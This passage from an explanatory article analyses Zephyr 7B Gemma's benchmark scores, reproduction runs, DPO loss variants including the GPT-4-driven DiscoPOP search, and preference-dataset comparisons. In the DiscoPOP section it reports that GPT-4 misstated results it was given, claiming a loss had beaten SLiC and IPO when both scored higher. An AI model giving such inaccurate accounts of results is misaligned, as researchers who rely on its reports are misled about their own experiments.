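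The preference stage may matter most on TruthfulQA. The Weights & Biases model, which had no preference tuning, scored 43.35, well below both Zephyrs. Beta had by far the longest DPO run and the highest score. But the SFT data also differed, so this is only a plausible explanation.

Part of the MT-Bench improvement could come from the DEITA data. Liu and colleagues' DPO model, built on Mistral 7B with DEITA data, scored 7.55. That is 0.21 above Beta, which has the same base model, and nearly half of the 0.47 that Zephyr 7B Gemma gained. Their preference pairs and settings differed from those of both Zephyr models, so the fraction is only a rough guide, but it is reason enough not to assume that the whole gain came from Gemma.

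### How a model can win on MT-Bench and lose elsewhere

A model can do well on conversation and badly on knowledge. In the table LMSYS published with MT-Bench, OpenAssistant-Pythia-12B scored 4.32 on MT-Bench and 27.0 on MMLU, where guessing gives 25. LLaMA-13B, a base model with no chat training, scored 47.0 on MMLU but only 2.61 on MT-Bench. Fine-tuning on conversations teaches a model how to present what it knows but adds little knowledge, and it may disturb the probabilities on which multiple-choice scores depend.

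The IFEval result is harder to explain this way, since chat training is supposed to teach a model to follow instructions. The choice of judge matters here because GPT-4 rates an answer as a whole, and it may give 8 out of 10 to a helpful reply that runs over a word limit or contains a forbidden comma. IFEval checks replies with a program, which would fail that one. Preference pairs based on GPT-4's general ratings would then teach the model to write replies that GPT-4 rates highly, with only weak pressure to meet exact requirements. But Zephyr 7B Beta also learned from GPT-4's ratings and scored 15 points higher, so the judge can't fully explain the low score.

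Test conditions could also have contributed. EleutherAI added IFEval to its program in version 0.4.1, and the developers wrote in the release notes that they hoped to add support for chat templates next. A chat model tested without its template may not stop where it should, and the extra text can violate the prompt's requirements. Hugging Face did not publish the set-up behind its IFEval figures, so it is impossible to tell whether this happened.

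As Tunstall and colleagues acknowledged, GPT-4 rates models that learned from it more highly. This bias is a good explanation for the lead over Google's assistant, which learned partly from human writing and preferences, but it explains the lead over Beta less well because both Zephyrs learned from OpenAI's models. The new recipe might have strengthened the bias a little, since Liu and colleagues used ChatGPT's quality scores to choose their SFT conversations.

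GPT-4's bias towards long answers could more easily explain the difference between the two Zephyrs' scores. The DEITA method favours long dialogues, and a model trained on them might write longer answers, which would help on MT-Bench and hurt on any IFEval prompt with a word limit. A simple test would be to count the words in both models' MT-Bench answers and compare the ratings of answers of similar length. Hugging Face published neither the lengths nor ratings from a second judge. Like the bias towards models that learned from GPT-4, this explanation is plausible for Zephyr 7B Gemma but untested. The uncertainty created by the small number of questions, however, follows from arithmetic and applies to any model.

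One outside test scored the model well below its official 7.81. In *Can't Reproduce MT Bench Results*, a user ran the standard LMSYS scripts on the released model and got 5.70. The printed average for the first turn, 5.696203, equals 450 points over 79 answers, so one of the 80 ratings seems to be missing, but a single rating cannot account for a two-point gap.

The cause remains unknown. The chat template is the obvious candidate, because the LMSYS software picks a template by matching words in the model's name. This name contains both "zephyr" and "gemma", but the model uses ChatML, which neither family normally uses. However, the user reported trying another suggested template without any improvement. A later repeat of the DPO stage scored much closer to the official figure, which suggests that the fault was in this user's set-up. The episode shows that a mistake in running MT-Bench can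 change a score by far more than the difference between the two Zephyrs.

MT-Bench has since lost most of its standing. GPT-4 scored 8.99 out of 10 in 2023, which left little room to distinguish better models, and LMSYS introduced a harder set of prompts, Arena-Hard, in 2024. In 2025 and 2026, MT-Bench was useful mainly for comparing small models with older ones that already had a score.

### Safety and early reactions

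None of the published tests measures safety, such as how often the model complies with harmful requests, how often it refuses harmless ones or how toxic its writing is. The closest on the model card is TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Hugging Face warns that it has not aligned the model to human preferences for safety and that the model can produce "problematic outputs (especially when prompted to do so)".

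*Gemma* reports that Google's own assistant, Gemma 7B Instruct, has a 58% win rate against Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 on safety, counting each tie as half a win, and 51.7% on following instructions, which is close enough to 50% to be chance. Zephyr 7B Gemma has none of Google's safety tuning because the H4 team started from the base model. The ChatGPT-written conversations in its SFT data may have taught it some refusals, but no one has published a measurement of this. Someone choosing between Zephyr 7B Gemma and Gemma 7B Instruct by MT-Bench alone would miss this difference.

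The Kaitchup wrote soon after the release that the new Zephyr did worse than the original on the standard benchmarks but better on MT-Bench. It still called the recipe "a good starting point" for fine-tuning Gemma.

In *No Gemma Fine-Tune Works Right*, a later post on the model's discussion page, a user who had spent months trying different programs complained that every version of Gemma 7B still made spelling and grammar mistakes or started writing code in the middle of unrelated tasks. These versions included Zephyr 7B Gemma, the OpenChat fine-tune, Google's assistant version and the base model. The user blamed Gemma's 256,000-entry vocabulary, which seemed too large for a model of this size, and argued that about 10,000 training examples were too few to correct the problem.

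This is an anecdote, with no prompts or sample outputs to check. If the description is accurate, the base model makes the same errors, so Gemma itself or the software running it is a more likely cause than the Zephyr recipe. Stray code could also come from a wrong template or a missing stop marker. The official scores cannot settle the matter, because multiple-choice tests don't measure spelling and a GPT-4 judge may miss an occasional slip in an otherwise helpful answer.

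## What happened when others repeated or changed the recipe

### Repeating the DPO stage

Lu and colleagues repeated the DPO stage from the H4 team's SFT checkpoint, with the same data and settings. Their model scored 7.888 on MT-Bench, against the official 7.810. The difference is about 12 points in total across 160 ratings, so their result supports the official score.

They also tested both models on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares two models' answers to about 800 instructions. The length-controlled win rate uses a statistical model to remove the advantage of longer answers. The official model had a length-controlled win rate of 59.9% against the SFT model, and the rerun had 63.3%, with standard errors of 0.4 and 0.3. If those errors are right, the two models really differ despite sharing a recipe. The raw win rates have larger errors, and the gap between them is only 1.6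 standard errors. The order was reversed against GPT-4's answers, where the official model had a length-controlled win rate of 14.7% and the rerun had 12.8%.

The same paper gives a better indication of how noisy MT-Bench scores are. It also tried DPO with 0.1 nats subtracted from the gap between the two answers. At a beta of 0.05, this changes the weight of any pair by at most 0.00125, so the loss is practically the same. The resulting model scored 7.709, 0.18 below the plain rerun. So a difference of that size between two recipes means little when each was run only once.

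Other people uploaded logs of their own repeats. The first three runs below used eight GPUs and the last used four.

| Run | Validation loss | Pairs ordered correctly (%) | Fall in chosen answers' log-probability (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 0.4695 | 71.9 | 67 |
| Repeat with Transformers 4.38.2 | 0.4621 | 72.9 | 58 |
| Repeat by fedyanin | 0.4658 | 72.9 | 82 |
| Repeat by chrlu | 0.4567 | 76.6 | 72 |

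The second, third and fourth of these logs are on Hugging Face. The text of the second doesn't include its maker's name. The third is by the user fedyanin, and the fourth is by chrlu, presumably Chris Lu.

The eight-GPU runs agree closely on loss, and their accuracy differs by only one correct pair out of 96. But the log-probability of the chosen answers fell by 58 nats in one run and 82 in another, so the models ended up at quite different distances from their shared starting point.

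Chrlu's 76.6% is higher than the official accuracy but was measured on different test pairs. The accuracies in chrlu's log are multiples of 1/188, while those in the official log are multiples of 1/96. Both fit a held-out set of about 750 pairs if the software recorded only one GPU's share, which would be 47 batches of four pairs on chrlu's four GPUs and 24 batches on the official run's eight. The log-probabilities at the start of training confirm that the pairs differed, because the same SFT model gave the rejected answers an average of −409 in chrlu's log and −360 in the official one.

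Two more repeats, *zephyr-gemma-dpo* and *zephyr-gemma-dpo-faithful*, ended with losses of 0.445 and 0.450. The first used a batch size of 64 instead of 128, which did no obvious harm.

These logs still don't measure run-to-run noise properly. All four runs in the table used random seed 42 and the same SFT model, so they mainly test differences in hardware and software. The user tanliboy, whose log is on Hugging Face, started from a new SFT model and got a similar loss (0.483) and accuracy (74.0%). But before DPO, that model gave the chosen answers an average log-probability of −696, against −362 for the H4 team's model. Something in the SFT stage or the text format must have been very different, though the final loss and accuracy don't show it.

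Accuracy is an especially poor guide. A run on Hugging Face that lists the untuned Gemma 7B as its starting model, with no SFT, reached 72.9%. The Gemma 2B run there reached 71.9%, the same as the official figure for the 7B model.

### The older recipe on Gemma

Weights & Biases is a company that makes software for tracking training runs. Weights & Biases' *Gemma 7B Zephyr DPO* adds the original recipe's preference stage to the company's SFT model. The leaderboard scores show almost no effect from that stage:

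| Test (%) | After SFT | After DPO | Official Zephyr 7B Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 61.43 | 60.84 | 58.45 |
| HellaSwag | 80.73 | 80.44 | 83.48 |
| MMLU | 60.33 | 60.60 | 60.68 |
| TruthfulQA | 43.35 | 42.48 | 52.07 |
| Winogrande | 74.19 | 75.37 | 74.19 |
| GSM8K | 49.81 | 49.96 | 45.56 |
| Average | 61.64 | 61.62 | 62.41 |

The official model's higher average comes entirely from TruthfulQA, where it leads the Weights & Biases DPO model by 9.6 points. It trails by an average of one point on the other five tests, with a 4.4-point gap on GSM8K.

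DPO slightly lowered the TruthfulQA score here, which weakens the idea that preference tuning alone explains the Zephyr models' scores on that benchmark. The official model's advantage must come from its SFT data, preference pairs or settings. A leaderboard result for the H4 team's SFT checkpoint would show whether the official model gained those points before or during DPO.

DPO may still have improved conversation, which the leaderboard barely tests. Weights & Biases also made two Gemma 2B models, one with SFT only and one with DPO added. A user of the site, eengad, ran MT-Bench on both and reported in *Question* that the score rose from 4.22 after SFT to 4.35 after DPO. The uploader replied that the run used a beta of 0.01, as in the original recipe.

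The gain of 0.13 is too small to trust, and the second score seems incomplete. It is printed as 4.347826, which is 600 points divided by 138 ratings, and no larger number of ratings up to the full 160 gives the same decimals. At least 22 ratings are therefore missing, and if they were for hard questions, leaving them out could explain the gain.

### Replacing the DPO loss

Lu and colleagues kept the SFT checkpoint, the preference pairs and the settings fixed and changed only the loss. They began with four published losses. In the formulas below, m is the margin and beta is 0.05.

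- DPO uses log(1 + e^(−m)), which keeps rewarding a larger margin, though less and less.
- SLiC uses max(0, 1 − m), so a pair has no further effect once its margin reaches 1.
- IPO uses (m/β − 1/(2β))². At this beta it aims for a gap of exactly 10 nats between the answers and penalises a larger gap as well as a smaller one.
- KTO treats the two answers separately. It compares a chosen answer's change in log-probability with the average change among rejected answers, and vice versa.

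On MT-Bench, DPO scored 7.888, SLiC 7.881, IPO 7.84 and KTO 7.603. The first three are too close to tell apart. KTO looks worse, but it did slightly better than DPO against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval.

The loss matters if it is implemented wrongly. An outside IPO run, *zephyr-7b-gemma-ipo*, ordered 80.2% of its test pairs correctly, the highest accuracy of any run described here. But its logged values only make sense if the software averaged log-probabilities over tokens while keeping a target gap of 10 nats. On that reading, with a beta of 0.05, each token of a chosen answer became about 20,000 times less likely on average, so the model would probably write nonsense.

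### How DiscoPOP searched for a new loss

Lu and colleagues wanted GPT-4 to invent better losses, so they gave it the code and MT-Bench scores of the four published ones and asked for a new function. GPT-4 replied with its reasoning, a name and the code. A quick test checked that the code ran and returned one value per pair, and any error message went back to GPT-4 for another attempt. If the code passed, the researchers trained a model with it, ran MT-Bench and gave GPT-4 the score before asking for the next idea. They evaluated about 100 functions this way.

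GPT-4 sometimes misstated the results it was given. After the loss that scored 7.709, it wrote that this loss had beaten SLiC and IPO, though both had scored higher. In the one full search log the paper includes, 14 functions ran successfully and only one scored above DPO.

The researchers named one discovered loss DiscoPOP:

$$f(m)=\left[1-\sigma(m/\tau)\right]\log\left(1+e^{-m}\right)+\sigma(m/\tau)\,e^{-m},\qquad \tau=0.05$$

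The factor σ(m/τ) acts almost like a switch, rising from 0.007 at a margin of −0.25 to 0.993 at 0.25. Pairs in the wrong order get the ordinary DPO loss, and pairs in the right order get an exponential loss. The exponential loss pushes harder on pairs that are only just in the right order. At a margin of 0.5 its slope is 0.61, compared with 0.38 for DPO, but by a margin of 3 the two slopes are nearly equal.

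Around a gap of zero, the switch from one formula to the other raises the loss, which creates a dip at −2.4 nats and a bump at +1.4. Every pair starts at zero, between the two, where the slope pushes the model towards the rejected answer. Pairs can still leave this region, because updates on other pairs change their probabilities too.

Lu and colleagues suggest that ambiguous pairs may fall in the dip. In a separate experiment with film reviews, 1.35% of training pairs lay between the dip and the bump. The two reviews in those pairs differed in sentiment score by 0.98 on average, compared with 3.86 over the whole set. The odd shape also has a drawback, as DiscoPOP failed to converge properly in the same experiment when beta was 0.01 or lower, or 2.5 or higher.

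### Did the new losses beat DPO?

The table gives AlpacaEval win rates with their standard errors. DBAQL and PADLL are two other losses from the search.

| Loss | MT-Bench | Win % against GPT-4 | Length-controlled win % against GPT-4 | Length-controlled win % against SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (official model) | 7.810 | 11.99 ± 1.00 | 14.73 ± 0.71 | 59.88 ± 0.41 |
| DPO (rerun) | 7.888 | 11.23 ± 0.97 | 12.81 ± 0.66 | 63.34 ± 0.30 |
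| KTO | 7.603 | 12.57 ± 1.00 | 13.58 ± 0.67 | 62.76 ± 0.31 |
| DBAQL | 7.978 | 10.68 ± 0.92 | 11.41 ± 0.57 | 54.40 ± 0.38 |
| PADLL | 7.941 | 14.07 ± 1.04 | 14.89 ± 0.66 | 64.14 ± 0.28 |
| DiscoPOP | 7.916 | 13.21 ± 1.02 | 14.78 ± 0.67 | 65.18 ± 0.32 |

DBAQL had the highest MT-Bench score but fell below DPO on AlpacaEval. Its win rate against GPT-4 was 10.68%, compared with 11.23% for DPO, a difference well within the margin of error. Its win rate against the SFT model was nine points lower than DPO's, which is more than the margin of error.

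DBAQL's formula makes its lead of 0.09 on MT-Bench even more surprising. It mixes the DPO loss with an exponential one and gives DPO a share of σ(V), where V is the variance of the gaps in a batch. Once those gaps differ by a few nats, σ(V) is almost 1, and the loss is nearly the same as DPO with a beta of about 0.056. The first few updates may have changed the course of training. But the lead is only half the difference between DPO and the practically identical loss that scored 7.709, so noise is enough to explain it.

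The evidence that DiscoPOP improves on DPO is weak. Against GPT-4, it leads the DPO rerun by 2.0 points, or 1.4 standard errors. With length control, it is nearly tied with the official DPO model, at 14.78% to 14.73%. Its clearest advantage is against the SFT model, where it beats the rerun by 1.8 points, but the two DPO models differ from each other by 3.5 points on that measure.

Choosing the best of many candidate losses further weakens the evidence that DiscoPOP beats DPO. If 100 losses were equally good and MT-Bench scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best would still score about 0.25 above the average by luck. Lu and colleagues rightly tested the winners on AlpacaEval, but they then used those held-out results to decide which loss to call DiscoPOP. A fair comparison would train DPO and DiscoPOP several times each, with different seeds, and test them on fresh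 prompts.

The DiscoPOP researchers also trained the same SFT checkpoint to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to human-chosen ones 88.3% of the time and the DiscoPOP model's 87.6% of the time, each with an error of about 1.1 percentage points. DPO did as well as the best alternative on this task.

### Separating the data, the loss and the base model

*Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (Alfano, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) came closest to the controlled comparison that the two official Zephyr models lack. They ran three epochs of SFT and one of DPO with a beta of 0.05, changing either the base model or the dataset. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged the answers against GPT-4's on AlpacaEval.

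| Base model and data, with DPO | Win % | Length-controlled win % |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, dpo-mix-7k | 30.7 ± 1.6 | 31.0 ± 0.3 |
| Mistral 7B, dpo-mix-7k | 32.8 ± 1.6 | 29.5 ± 0.3 |
| Gemma 7B, capybara-7k | 37.9 ± 1.7 | 32.8 ± 0.2 |

Gemma and Mistral each lead on one measure, so neither is clearly the better base for chat. Changing the dataset raised the raw win rate by 7.2 points and the length-controlled win rate by 1.8. Alfano and colleagues define supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as imitation of the chosen answers, so the new data probably affected both SFT and preference tuning.

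Their own loss starts by imitating chosen answers and gradually shifts to comparing pairs. Its best version beat DPO's raw win rate in all three settings, by 8.8 points on Mistral. Its length-controlled win rate ranged from 1.9 points below DPO's to 1.1 points above. Much of the apparent gain from a new loss may therefore come from longer answers.

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested dpo-mix-7k, the preference data behind Zephyr 7B Gemma, on Llama 3 8B after SFT on UltraChat. DPO on this data raised the model's AlpacaEval win rate from 10.2% to 12.2% but lowered its length-controlled win rate from 3.7% to 2.9%. With the much larger UltraFeedback dataset, DPO brought the two rates to 16.8% and 9.4%.

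The gain may be small partly because the paired answers are often rated similarly. In about half the pairs in both datasets, the two ratings differ by less than one point. Argilla's filter for highly rated chosen answers does not remove these pairs. When Pang and colleagues trained on equal samples of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, results were best with large rating differences and worst with small ones.

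Their remedy is to use DPO on the clear pairs, then SFT on the chosen answers from the close ones. On dpo-mix-7k, this raised the two win rates to 20.6% and 9.2%. The method applies a different loss to each group of pairs, so it is hard to separate the effect of the loss from that of the data.

The same paper compares DPO with other preference-tuning methods on UltraFeedback, using GPT-4.1 as the judge. On Llama 3 8B, DPO raised the MT-Bench score from 4.82 to 5.94, and IPO and KTO did slightly better, at 6.01 and 6.03. On Mistral 7B, DPO raised the score from 4.53 to 5.14, but IPO and KTO did much worse, at 4.73 and 4.56. The ranking of losses therefore didn't carry over from one base model to the other. On both models, adding a preference stage helped more than replacing DPO with the best alternative.

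Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared five public preference datasets in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, keeping the DPO training settings fixed. They averaged scores on 14 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and instruction-following. For a Llama 3.1 8B model, the average was 50.1 after SFT. DPO raised it to 54.0 with the best dataset, TuluDPO, but only to 50.2 with a set of coding preferences. The datasets differ greatly in size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of data quality.

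Preference data could improve each model, but the base model had a larger effect on the scores. A Qwen 2.5 7B model trained on the same SFT data averaged 56.6 before any preference tuning, more than Llama reached with any of the five preference datasets.

Two results bear on the weaknesses of Zephyr 7B Gemma. On IFEval, training on TuluDPO raised the Llama model's score from 72.5 to 80.4, while training on UltraFeedback lowered it to 71.6. On TruthfulQA, the gain ranged from 0.6 to 9.9 points, depending on the dataset. Scores on both benchmarks evidently depend on the choice of preference data as well as on whether the model has preference tuning.

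Djuhera and colleagues also checked the labels with a separate reward model, which agreed with only 70% to 80% of them in four of the datasets, including UltraFeedback. Since dpo-mix-7k draws partly on UltraFeedback, the 72% accuracy in the official Zephyr log may be close to the highest possible with dpo-mix-7k's labels.

Hugging Face also kept changing its recipe. In the Alignment Handbook's news log, Zephyr 141B appears six weeks after the Gemma model. The newer model used Mixtral 8x22B as its base and was trained with ORPO, which combines SFT and preference training in a single stage. Later entries cover the small SmolLM models, ending with the full post-training recipe for SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter reasoning model.

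Djuhera and colleagues also compared preference datasets on SmolLM3's public SFT checkpoint, which averaged 46.6 before DPO. TuluDPO raised the average to 50.9 and UltraFeedback to 49.6, while the other three datasets lowered it slightly.
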